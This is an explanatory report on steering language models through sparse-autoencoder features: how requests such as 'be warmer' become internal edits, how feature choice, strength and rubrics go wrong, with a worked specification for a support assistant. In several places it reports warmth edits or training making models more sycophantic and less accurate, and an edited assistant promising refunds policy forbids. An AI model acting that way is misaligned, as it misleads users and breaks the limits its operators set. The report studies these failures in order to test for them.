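# Errors in turning a plain-language request into a change inside a language model

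## What is edited inside a model, and where a request can go wrong

Developers usually change how a language model behaves by rewriting its prompt or training it further. They can also change the numbers the model computes while it runs, without altering the prompt or the trained weights. Such a change is an *edit*. With some tools, a person can type a request such as "be more empathetic", and an automated *translator* decides which parts of the model's internal activity to alter and by how much. Sometimes an error in the translation makes the edited model do something the person did not mean. This report calls that a *specification error*, because the literature has no settled name for the problem. The evidence comes from research on steering models through their internals and on labelling what those internals respond to.

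In a January 2025 experiment, Auto Steer was asked to make a Llama model (one of Meta's open-weight models) more creative. Auto Steer is a tool from the company Goodfire that builds an edit from example texts. The prompt was to write a story about a magical forest. Without the edit, the model began a conventional tale with whispering trees and golden fireflies. With it, the output began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas thoughts flowing ideas" and continued in the same way.

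The edit plainly failed, but we can't tell why from the output. A translator turns *features* up or down. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that seems to correspond to a concept. Auto Steer may have picked the wrong feature, turned a feature up too far, or done both. The wrong feature could be one for creativity as a subject, as in an essay on brainstorming, when the person wanted the writing itself to be creative.

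*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about the wrong-subject explanation, even though the vocabulary of the broken story seems to favour it. The researchers steered Google's Gemma 2 with two features and had it continue a sentence beginning "She saw". One feature responds to the word "primary" in text the model reads but has almost no influence on what the model writes. At high strength it produced "school school school". The other feature promotes words for hair, and at high strength it produced "hair hair hair". The bad choice and the good one broke down in the same way, and differed only at lower strengths, where the hair feature gave a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair and the "primary" feature gave nothing the researchers could count as an effect.

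High "contamination" in text steered towards a chosen topic is another ambiguous symptom. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) traces it either to features that are not specific enough to the target or to a steering strength that is too *small* for the model. Someone who reads only the steered text could adjust the strength in the wrong direction.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

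A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *activation*. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

Most edits target the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of a token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because a translator can add its own list of numbers much as a layer would. Every later layer can then read that addition, including layers whose work has nothing to do with the request. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)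 makes the general point that, because contributions add up, the output of any component can influence any later component, adjacent or not.

Translating a request into an edit is hard partly because a single number in the list rarely stands for a single concept, such as empathy or creativity. A neuron, the basic computing unit of a layer, is often *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons, and lets the patterns overlap. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes some interference, which the network can tolerate because most concepts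 are absent from most texts.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored additional features along directions that were not all perpendicular to each other. The researchers were cautious about how far this result applies to real models, but it has become the standard picture. It implies that an edit that pushes an activation along one feature's direction also moves it a little along neighbouring ones.

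### Features and their labels

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature values *a*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

a = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D a + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ removes negative values, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, which means that the second formula can also read

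ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where *d₁* is the direction of the first feature and *a₁* says how active that feature is. Training rewards the SAE for an accurate copy ĥ and, in the common design, penalises it for using many features at once. Some SAEs enforce the limit directly. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, kept only the 50 or 100 largest values for each token, out of dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features. They trained a separate SAE for every layer of every model, so a feature number means nothing outside the layer it came from.

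An SAE reproduces a model's activations imperfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The team also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model. A user may therefore request something for which the SAE has no feature, and the translator can then only choose a similar one.

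Features come out of training as numbers without names. To name them, researchers typically collect texts on which a feature is active and ask another language model what the texts have in common. The answer becomes the feature's *label*. This label describes when the feature is active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that earlier work established that such labels can fail a test of what the feature causes.

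At this point, a topic can be mistaken for a trait. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to make too much of a feature connected with lying, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. They also found that many features respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete cases of it. One feature, for example, was active on essays about security vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. A feature labelled "creativity" could be active on inventive prose, on advice columns about inventiveness, or on both, and the label would not show which.

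### Adding a direction or fixing a value

With a feature in hand, the usual edit is one line of arithmetic. *Qwen-Scope* writes it as

h′ = h + αd

Here *h* is the original activation, *d* the feature's direction and *α* the strength. A positive *α* turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. The model then continues its computation with *h′* in place of *h*. The Qwen Team give two cases in which this produced the result a person would have wanted. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, they found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the stray text. Turning up a feature for classical Chinese moved a modern story into a classical style while keeping to the sense of the prompt. These are selected examples reported without a success rate, but they show that a feature can represent a style as well as a subject.

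The alternative is to fix ("clamp") the feature at a chosen value *v*, whatever its value was before. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an edit of this kind that leaves alone whatever the SAE failed to copy. The arithmetic then comes down to

h′ = h + (v − a)d

where *a* is the feature's value on the current token. Suppose v is 10. On a token where the feature is off, the edit adds 10 units of d, and on a token where it already stands at 8, the edit adds 2. Simple addition with α = 10 would add 10 units in both places. Fixing the value thus evens out a feature across a text, while addition pushes hardest, relative to what is needed, where the feature was already active.

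In the best-known clamp, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature influences behaviour, but it would have been a failed response to the request "mention the Golden Gate Bridge more often".

The same strength number can mean different things in different tools, because some measure strength in multiples of a feature's maximum and others in raw units. Neuronpedia's public tool lets users search for features by label and set strengths with sliders. Its guide, *Steering*, lists simple addition as the default method and a cap on the activation along the chosen direction as one alternative. Goodfire has retired its SAE demo and programming interface.

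### From the sentence to the behaviour

Several decisions determine how a request changes the edited model's behaviour, and each can go wrong separately. The request must first become a *tested description*, a statement of what the outputs should show that is precise enough to check. The description guides the choice of features, and each feature needs a strength. The edited model then receives prompts that nobody tried beforehand.

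| Link | What can go wrong | With "more creative", for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sentence has several readings | Stranger plots, fresher images or a looser form |
| Tested description | The statement captures a stand-in for what the person meant | "Mentions imagination and new ideas" |
| Chosen features | The features detect the concept without producing it, concern the topic instead of the trait, or carry unrelated concepts | A feature for texts about brainstorming |
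| Strengths | A value is too high, has the wrong sign or is out of proportion to the others | The story collapses into repeated words |
| Behaviour | The edit works on the trial prompts and does something else on others | Better stories, but invented details in factual answers |

Mistakes early in the chain are harder to catch because the later steps can all faithfully follow the wrong target. If the description of "creative" amounts to "mentions imagination and new ideas", the broken forest story fits it very well. Arad and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem in their experiments. Their measure of success counts how often a feature's characteristic words appear in the generated text, and by that count alone "hair hair hair" would score best. They therefore excluded any strength that produced more than three such words per text on average. Among the rest, they preferred strengths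 that produced text a second language model scored as plausible.

Choosing features can go wrong because the easiest evidence to collect is about which texts activate a feature, rather than how the feature affects the output. Arad and colleagues scored features separately for how well they match the words that activate them and for how much they raise the probability of those words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. A translator that relies only on activating texts will therefore tend to find features that are good detectors, and whether they also steer the model is largely a matter of luck.

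The last link is easy to overlook because each choice up to that point may look sound. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that is active on many kinds of programming mistakes, from misspelt variable names to division by zero. Someone who wanted a model to write code with fewer bugs might reasonably reduce this feature's activation. When the researchers did so on a prompt containing a faulty function, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of input to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly. Changing the same feature in the same direction produced nearly the opposite of the request in the first case and exactly what was requested in the second.

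### Weak edits and unwelcome requests

An edit can target the right thing but be too weak to show, which is not a specification error. At the lowest strength Arad and colleagues tried, the hair feature produced a sentence about a woman in black clothes, the same sentence the useless "primary" feature produced. Increasing the strength fixed the hair feature's output. A weak edit is unlikely to be mistaken for a success because it leaves the text mostly unchanged, whereas a specification error changes the text and may look like a success.

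Increasing the strength of an edit does not always help, though. Goodfire found that intervening on some features worked reliably, while intervening on others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company guessed that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at a single layer captures and edits only part of them. If so, a weak effect can also mean that the translator picked a feature it cannot properly control.

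Other unwelcome results come from the request itself rather than from a mistake by the translator. A model told to be concise will leave out steps in its explanations, whether the instruction is applied through the prompt or an edit. To distinguish these results from translation errors, one can put the same request in the prompt and check whether the same result appears.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer for 14 requests, among them "empathetic and supportive" and "creative and imaginative", on 171 multiple-choice exam questions. The requests themselves did no damage, even though some suited the task badly, such as a request for empathy on a physics question. The smaller of the two Llama models answered 64% of the questions correctly with no request and 66% with the request in its prompt, but only 46% under Auto Steer. Coherence,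 on a five-point scale, stayed at about 4.6 with prompting and fell to 2.2 with Auto Steer. Sprejer and colleagues concluded that most of the harm came from the way Auto Steer intervenes rather than from the requested behaviours. However, they tested only the default strength, so the harm may be largely due to that setting.

The comparison also somewhat favours prompting. On the larger model, putting the request in the prompt raised the score for the requested behaviour only from 3.09 to 3.11, while Auto Steer raised it to 3.57. An instruction that changes almost nothing will not do much harm either, so prompting is a fair control only where it produces about as much of the requested behaviour as the edit does.

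## Writing the request as something that can be tested

As a running example, suppose the manager of a broadband company types one sentence into a translator, "make the support assistant warmer". The manager probably has in mind a better reply to an upset customer, but the sentence conveys little of that. It leaves open whether warmth is a way of writing or something to write about, how much warmer the replies should be, which conversations and customers the change is for, and what has to stay the same. The translator must settle most of this to build an edit, so it falls back on its defaults.

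The defaults are fairly easy to find in Goodfire's *Auto Steer* documentation. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds features that distinguish the two groups, and sets those features to values that encourage the behaviour.

| Left open | Auto Steer's default | What the person can write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trait or topic | Whatever its own examples happen to contrast | Replies that have the trait without mentioning it |
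| How much | Values chosen to encourage the behaviour | A minimum and a maximum change |
| Which conversations | All of them | A condition that switches the edit on |
| Which users | Everyone | The groups to include and leave out |
| What must stay the same | No documented step protects anything | A list of behaviours, each with a limit |

The first row matters most because an error there affects all the others. A *trait* is how a text is written, and a *topic* is what it is about. The sentence "Our company believes in kindness" is about warmth, but a cold assistant could write it. If the generated warm examples all mention feelings and the other examples never do, features for text about feelings will separate the two groups just as well as features for a friendly manner.

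### What happens to unstated requirements

Defaults sometimes match what the person wanted, and the best evidence on how often comes from research on prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the models also met the unstated half.

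In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Warmth in customer support mostly depends on circumstances too, because someone who has been offline for four days needs a different reply from someone changing a postal address.

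A model that meets an unstated requirement by default may also stop doing so when its developer updates it. Large drops in performance after updates were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. This risk is probably greater for an edit than for a prompt, because a new model usually needs a new feature dictionary, so the request has to be translated again.

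Even a single word can cause unwanted behaviour. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) estimated what each of many descriptive phrases does inside a model when it appears in a prompt, then looked for pairs that had similar effects although people expected them not to. One such pair for Llama 3 8B was "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". When the researchers asked for enthusiastic articles, a GPT-4 judge rated them more dishonest than the plain versions 97% of the time. This is one of the extreme pairs. Across a sample of the pairs flagged for this model and task, the predicted side effect appeared about 80% of the time, compared with 48% for pairs that people found surprising but that the researchers had picked without examining the model.

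Spelling out every requirement can also hurt performance. Yang and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a further limitation of edits with SteerEval, a benchmark that sets the same target at three levels of detail. For example, the target is enthusiasm in general at the first level, celebratory emphasis at the second, and the word "hooray" at the third.

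The team compared prompting with three methods that add a direction to the activations, none of them based on SAE features. Scores ran from 0 to 4 and combined the target behaviour with fluency and following the user's instructions. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting stayed around 3 at every level. The best steering method fell from 2.94 at the first level to 1.72 at the third, and a simpler method fell from 2.76 to 0.07. At the first level, steering sometimes matched or beat prompting.

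For the support assistant, this suggests using the edit to produce a friendly manner and leaving any required phrase to the prompt or to ordinary software. Exact wording is still useful in tests, because a program can count how often it appears.

### Criteria and examples

Sprejer and colleagues scored how well outputs met each request by having GPT-4o-mini break the request into weighted criteria. For "Be emotional and empathetic", the criteria were emotional expression (2 points), understanding of the user's feelings (2 points) and a supportive tone (1 point). With a few changes, the same method can turn a request into a specification before anyone builds the edit.

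A reply can fail an essential criterion and still get a moderate total. For example, a gushing reply in a caring tone that ignores the customer's situation scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which counts as moderately empathetic under the rubric. The specification should therefore set a minimum score for each essential criterion. The criteria also need to fit the conversations. Full marks for understanding require "full understanding and validation of emotions", but a physics question usually expresses no emotions, so a model could earn those marks only by inventing some.

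Sprejer and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to leave out safety, ethics and anything else beyond the request. That makes sense for measuring the requested behaviour alone, but a high score is then no evidence that the assistant's other behaviour stayed the same. The behaviours to be preserved therefore need their own list.

Examples then show what the criteria mean. They work best in pairs that differ only in the quality at issue. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark this way, and rewrote the questions so that the wording of a question wouldn't itself prompt the target behaviour. Suppose a customer writes that the connection has been down since Monday and that they missed a job interview because of it:

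| Reply | What it illustrates |
|---|---|
| "An engineer can visit tomorrow between 8 and 12." | Neither trait nor topic |
| "I'm sorry the outage cost you that interview. An engineer can visit tomorrow between 8 and 12." | The trait without the topic |
| "Empathy is at the heart of our service. An engineer can visit tomorrow between 8 and 12." | The topic without the trait |
| "I'm sorry the outage cost you that interview. We'll refund the whole month." | The trait, with a promise that company policy forbids |

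A translator that learned only from the first two replies might still confuse sympathy with apology. Adding a few more pairs, including some with warm replies that don't contain "sorry", would make that less likely.

### What warmth can cost

The fourth reply is warm but wrong, and training a model to be warm can make such replies more common. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite real chatbot responses in a warmer style and trained five models on the results. On four sets of factual questions, the warm models' error rates averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and the warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

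The researchers had told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy of every response it rewrote, but the trained models still became less accurate. An instruction to keep the facts right therefore does not replace a test for accuracy. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on general knowledge, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

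Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on conversations from the same public collection without changing the tone, and found losses at least as large as those from warm training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the neutral version lost 14 points on a mathematics test, while the warm version gained 2. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between chatty training data and factual test questions.

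Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control, in which they trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training itself did little harm in their set-up. Even neutral training did damage in Shi and colleagues' set-up, perhaps because they used nearly ten times as many conversations.

For edits, which involve no retraining of the model, the results from prompting are more relevant. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same instruction halved the score for medical reasoning but raised the score for mathematics from 39% to 65%. Because the effect of warmth on accuracy varies this much, the company will have to measure it on its own assistant. If the loss also appears when the request is in the prompt, the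 manager has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra warmth. It is better to decide this before anyone sees the new replies, since their charm could influence the decision.

### Limiting where the edit applies

Some of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable. Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for warmth with emotional messages and directness with factual ones. Of the eight prompts tested, this one gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score, and its mathematics score stayed within about one point of its baseline.

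An edit can include a condition that determines when it applies. Goodfire documented an example for its now-retired programming interface, in which the edit turns up a feature for talking like a pirate only while a feature for whales is above 0.75. The model then answers questions about whales in pirate speech and other questions normally. Developers could join several conditions with "and" or "or", or have the model stop writing when a condition was met.

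A condition needs a feature that is a good detector, whether or not it influences the output. Arad and colleagues found some features useless for steering because they respond to words without making the model more likely to produce them, but these features could still work well in a condition.

Goodfire also offered a tool, AutoConditional, that wrote the condition from a sentence. This adds a second translation, where the same errors can occur. In one of the company's examples, "when the model talks about whales and penguins" becomes a condition that requires both animals. Someone who meant either animal would get no effect from a conversation about whales alone. Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide aims to make the model funny when it is "talking like a pirate", but the description it passes to AutoConditional is just "pirates". This changes the condition from a way of speaking to a topic, so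 a serious history of piracy would also satisfy it.

The broadband company could avoid some of this by checking conditions outside the model where it can. Its customer database already records whether an account belongs to a household or a business, so ordinary software can switch the edit on or off more reliably than a feature can. The database doesn't record whether a customer is upset, so that condition depends on a feature and the threshold set for it. If the threshold is too low, the edit also affects people who only want their balance, and if it is too high, the edit misses customers who complain politely.

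### When the rubric contains the same mistake

If the translator treats "warm" as "agrees with the customer", and the language model that writes the scoring rubric does the same, the edited assistant will agree with everyone and still get the top score.

One model or automated process commonly handles several steps, so the same misreading can affect both the edit and its test. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the criteria for Sprejer and colleagues and scored the outputs against them. In *PERSONA* (2026), a method for steering personality, one automated process uses a description of a trait to generate the contrasting prompts that define the edit, the test questions and the scoring rubric. A misreading of the description could pass into all three. Jones and colleagues warn of the same problem with their "enthusiastic" articles, since an AI judge may accept a dishonest text as enthusiastic.

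Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five cases in which one judge was confidently wrong. In each case, all five judges tested gave the top mark for coherence, one level above the human label. Panels of diverse judges did not help in that study, possibly because the judges' errors were correlated.

Criteria written by people are a better safeguard. *RubricBench* (2026) rated 17.9% of the rules in model-written rubrics as barely necessary, against 10.1% in human-written ones. For an impossible programming request, the human-written rubric required the answer to state that the task was impossible, while the model-written one checked for particular software libraries. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones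 improved the accuracy of AI judges by 27% on average.

Even a sound rubric is of little use if it barely affects the judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have reversed each time, but did so for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A small model had written the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain figures this low. Warmth may be an especially hard case, because *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges consistently had difficulty assessing whether a response kept to a persona.

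The company can run the same check by changing "friendly" to "curt" in its rubric and seeing whether the scores reverse. Before making the edit, it should also have people compare some replies, then revise the rubric where the judge's choices differ from theirs. *PReMISE* (2026) sets out a procedure for this, based on the principle that one judge with two rubrics is effectively two different evaluators.

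For a quality like empathy, comparing two replies is safer than rating each one. Shi and colleagues found that people give the same text widely different empathy scores but tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic. When they tested automatic scorers on such pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 78% of the time. The warmth metric that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to track their models' training agreed only 31% of the time, although human raters had also confirmed that those models' outputs seemed warmer.

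### The specification for the warmer assistant

All the details and limits below are invented. Another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Request | "Make the support assistant warmer." |
| Meaning | Replies acknowledge the customer's problem and use friendly, plain language. Warmth is a manner of writing and never the subject. |
| Acknowledgement (2 points) | 0: none. 1: a stock phrase that would fit any complaint. 2: a reference to this customer's difficulty. |
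| Tone (2 points) | 0: curt or bureaucratic. 1: polite. 2: friendly. |
| Help (1 point) | The reply offers a next step. |
| Minimum | A reply with 0 for acknowledgement fails, whatever its total. |
| Amount | In 200 pairs of replies, people pick the edited one as warmer at least 70% of the time and call it excessive at most 5% of the time. |
| Scope | On for household customers with faults, complaints or cancellations. Off for identity checks, fraud reports, legal notices and business accounts. |
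| Preserved: accuracy | On 1,000 questions about bills, policies and faults, correct answers fall by at most 3 percentage points, margin of error included. |
| Preserved: accuracy under pressure | The same limit holds separately when the customer is upset and when the customer states a false belief. |
| Preserved: policy | No unauthorised refund or promise in 300 conversations in which the customer presses for one. |
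| Preserved: safety | All 50 test reports of an overheating router receive the existing safety instructions. |
| Preserved: length | The median reply stays within 15% of its present length. |
| Comparisons | The unedited assistant, with and without the same request in its prompt. |

The limits have to be large enough for the tests to detect a change of that size. If 6% of the 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 2 × √(0.06 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. An edit with a measured fall of 1 point would pass the 3-point limit, but one with a fall of 2 points would not. Testing a limit of half a point would require many more questions.

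Even if the policy test turns up no forbidden promises in 300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such conversations a month would still make about 100 forbidden promises a month.

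## Systems that choose features by search or from examples

Once the broadband company has settled what it means by "warmer", a translator must find features that produce it. Some translators search the feature labels for a match to the request, and others compare texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't. Both methods produce an edit set, which is a short list of features and their strengths. For example, an edit set for the support assistant might set "the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration" to 0.3 and "bureaucratic language" to −0.2. The manager can read the list and object to an entry before any customer talks to the edited model.

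### Matching the request to labels

Searching labels is much like searching documents by meaning. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, processes every label in advance. It then processes the request, and the search ranks the labels by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

Here *q* is the list for the request and *l* is the list for a label. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The formula doesn't involve the language model to be edited, so the search depends entirely on the labels. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* says that steering relies on earlier steps, including good labeling.

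*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a visual tool built around this kind of search. It covers 16,384 features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, about 426,000 in all, each with a label written by GPT-4o-mini. The right feature could be in any layer, so the tool first recommends a layer. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the request, ranks the layers within each set by how many of its labels they contain, and averages each layer's three ranks. The user then browses a map of the recommended layer's features, picks one, tests it on their own texts and sets its strength by hand.

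The tool also helps users reword ambiguous requests, such as "interest", which could refer to money, hobbies or attention. When a user typed "plant", GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", which excludes the sense of a factory. The user accepted the suggestion after seeing that it had more close matches among the labels. That is a weak reason, because more matches mean that the new wording resembles the existing labels, which is no evidence that it is closer to what the user meant.

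A user chose a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but one of the texts that activated it strongly used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature seemed to respond mainly to the word itself. To test its effect on the output, the user turned the feature up while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden, and the model used more botanical vocabulary. A sentence about a steelworks would have been a harder test, because a sentence about a garden already favours the botanical meaning.

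A search for "warmer" could fail in the same way by returning features for temperature. Even if it matched the right sense of the word, it could return features for a topic instead of a trait. In Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the label "Speculative discussion of emotional states and feelings" describes a topic. Other labels describe something the assistant does, such as listing drawbacks in a numbered format. The manager would therefore probably do better to search for "the assistant acknowledges the customer's problem in a friendly tone" than for "warmth" or "empathy".

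Some features are missing from the search. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B, partly because they never became active and partly because they were harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Removing them prevents people from turning them up, but also from turning them down. A company that asked for fewer violent details would get the remaining features with the closest labels.

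### Ten concepts and twenty features

Li and colleagues leave the choice of feature and strength to a person. Farhang, Erickson and Yue, in *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, hand both to software. Their goal was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer more test questions correctly, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 reads 24 sample questions with their answers and writes ten separate concepts that should help with such questions, each phrased as an instruction.
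2. A label search finds the two features closest to each concept, which gives 20 features out of 65,536.
3. An optimiser sets a strength between −0.3 and 0.3 for each feature.
4. The researchers keep the three combinations that score best on the training questions and test them on new ones.

The third step needs an efficient method because even three possible strengths per feature give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Farhang and colleagues used *Bayesian optimisation*. The optimiser tries one combination, measures the model's accuracy on up to 500 questions, updates an estimate of which strengths work well, and uses that estimate to choose the next combination. It ran 100 trials, stopping unpromising ones early.

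With 20 strengths to adjust, some combination will probably raise the training score by luck, whatever the features are. The researchers therefore ran the same optimiser on 20 random features, including one for bankruptcy proceedings and one for the letters "sk". On XWinograd, a common-sense test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence, the features found using Claude's concepts carried over to new questions much better than the random ones. Edits tuned only on the English questions also helped in Portuguese, and to some extent in Japanese and Chinese. On a test of logical relations between sentences, two of the three best combinations beat the unedited model. The gain was small for judging whether product reviews were positive, where the unedited model was already right about 94% of the time.

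This is decent evidence that labels help identify which features to change, although it comes from one small model and one dictionary. It is weaker evidence that each individual choice was right. The 20 features for product reviews include "Software bugs and defect tracking" and two about recommendation systems, the algorithms that suggest products. Claude's concepts were probably about product faults and reviewers' recommendations, and the search matched the words in the wrong sense. The features for logical relations include one for "Technical boilerplate code".

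The optimiser can mask such mistakes by setting a useless feature's strength close to zero, or by giving a negative strength to a feature that Claude's concept was supposed to encourage. The edit may still work, but a person reading the edit set could no longer rely on the concepts to explain it.

This procedure is also harder to use for a request like "warmer", which has no answer key like the one Farhang and colleagues could optimise against. The broadband company has only its rubric and a language model to apply it, and 100 rounds of optimisation would favour whatever strengths that model scores too highly.

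### How Auto Steer uses examples

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats SAE features as detectors without known labels. If labels are only notes added later, a translator can ignore them and look for features that respond differently to two sets of text, as Auto Steer does.

*Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) announced Goodfire's first public steering tool, a desktop interface for Llama 3 8B, in September. Goodfire released Auto Steer that December with Ember, its programming interface for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It presented Auto Steer as a response to the difficulty of finding the right features and strengths by hand in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

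The user describes the behaviour and names the model. Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, picks features from them and returns a list of those features with a value for each. Users can change the number of features and add their own edits. Goodfire advises them to describe the behaviour specifically and to test the result.

Goodfire's documentation gives no formula for identifying the features. The simplest approach would be to average each feature's value over both sets of examples and subtract:

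Δⱼ = (average of aⱼ with the behaviour) − (average of aⱼ without it)

The translator would then keep the features with the largest differences. *SAIF*, an earlier method, is similar but compares how often each feature is active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that choosing features mainly by such statistics is not the best way to steer, and that adding similar features improves the result. This may be because an SAE often splits one concept among several features, so the few with the largest differences cover only part of it.

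Goodfire also offered the comparison as a separate function that developers could run on their own examples. The sample code in Goodfire's *Accessing Features* shows how easily those examples can differ in an unintended way. The code is labeled in a comment as a comparison of formal and informal conversations. The formal reply begins "I'm doing well", and the informal one begins "Arr my spirits be high". Features for pirate speech would separate these two conversations at least as well as features for informality, yet the code stores the result under the name "informal_features". A later function can re-sort features by how well they fit a phrase such as "writing style", but pirate speech also fits that phrase. The example is only meant to show developers the syntax, and one conversation on each side is far too few. A larger set could still have the same problem if every informal reply were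 in pirate speech.

A feature can also separate the examples perfectly but have no influence on the output, as with the "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues tested. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) avoids this by listing keywords for each reasoning strategy and keeping only features that strongly promote several of them, which eliminates 99% of the irrelevant features. It then tests the remaining candidates on a small set of problems and picks the one that controls the strategy best. This works when a behaviour has characteristic words. The obvious keyword for warmth is "sorry", but a translator that relied on it would produce an assistant that apologises a lot.

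### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. Their method also turns a trait description into contrasting examples, but it needs no SAE. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) applied it to seven pairs of opposite traits, including apathetic versus empathetic.

For each trait they used five instructions that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite, and had the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and the researchers kept only those with at least 50 points out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They recorded the model's activations at each layer, averaged them over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other:

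v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Here *h⁺* are the activations of the *n₊* answers that show the trait, and *h⁻* are those of the *n₋* answers that show its opposite. The edit adds *αv* to the activations at one layer near the middle of the model. A negative *α* pushes the model towards the opposite trait, so the apathy vector also serves as an edit for empathy.

The method is practical to run on many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240, using a frontier model to write the instructions, and dropped traits for which too few pairs of instructions produced a clear difference in the judge's scores.

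The vector *v* is harder to interpret than an edit set because its thousands of numbers have no labels. A person can still read the instructions that produced it, and these can reveal side effects. For example, one of Wu and Henriksson's instructions for apathy asks for "emotional detachment and minimal engagement". Minimal engagement probably makes answers shorter as well as colder, in which case an edit away from apathy would also make them longer.

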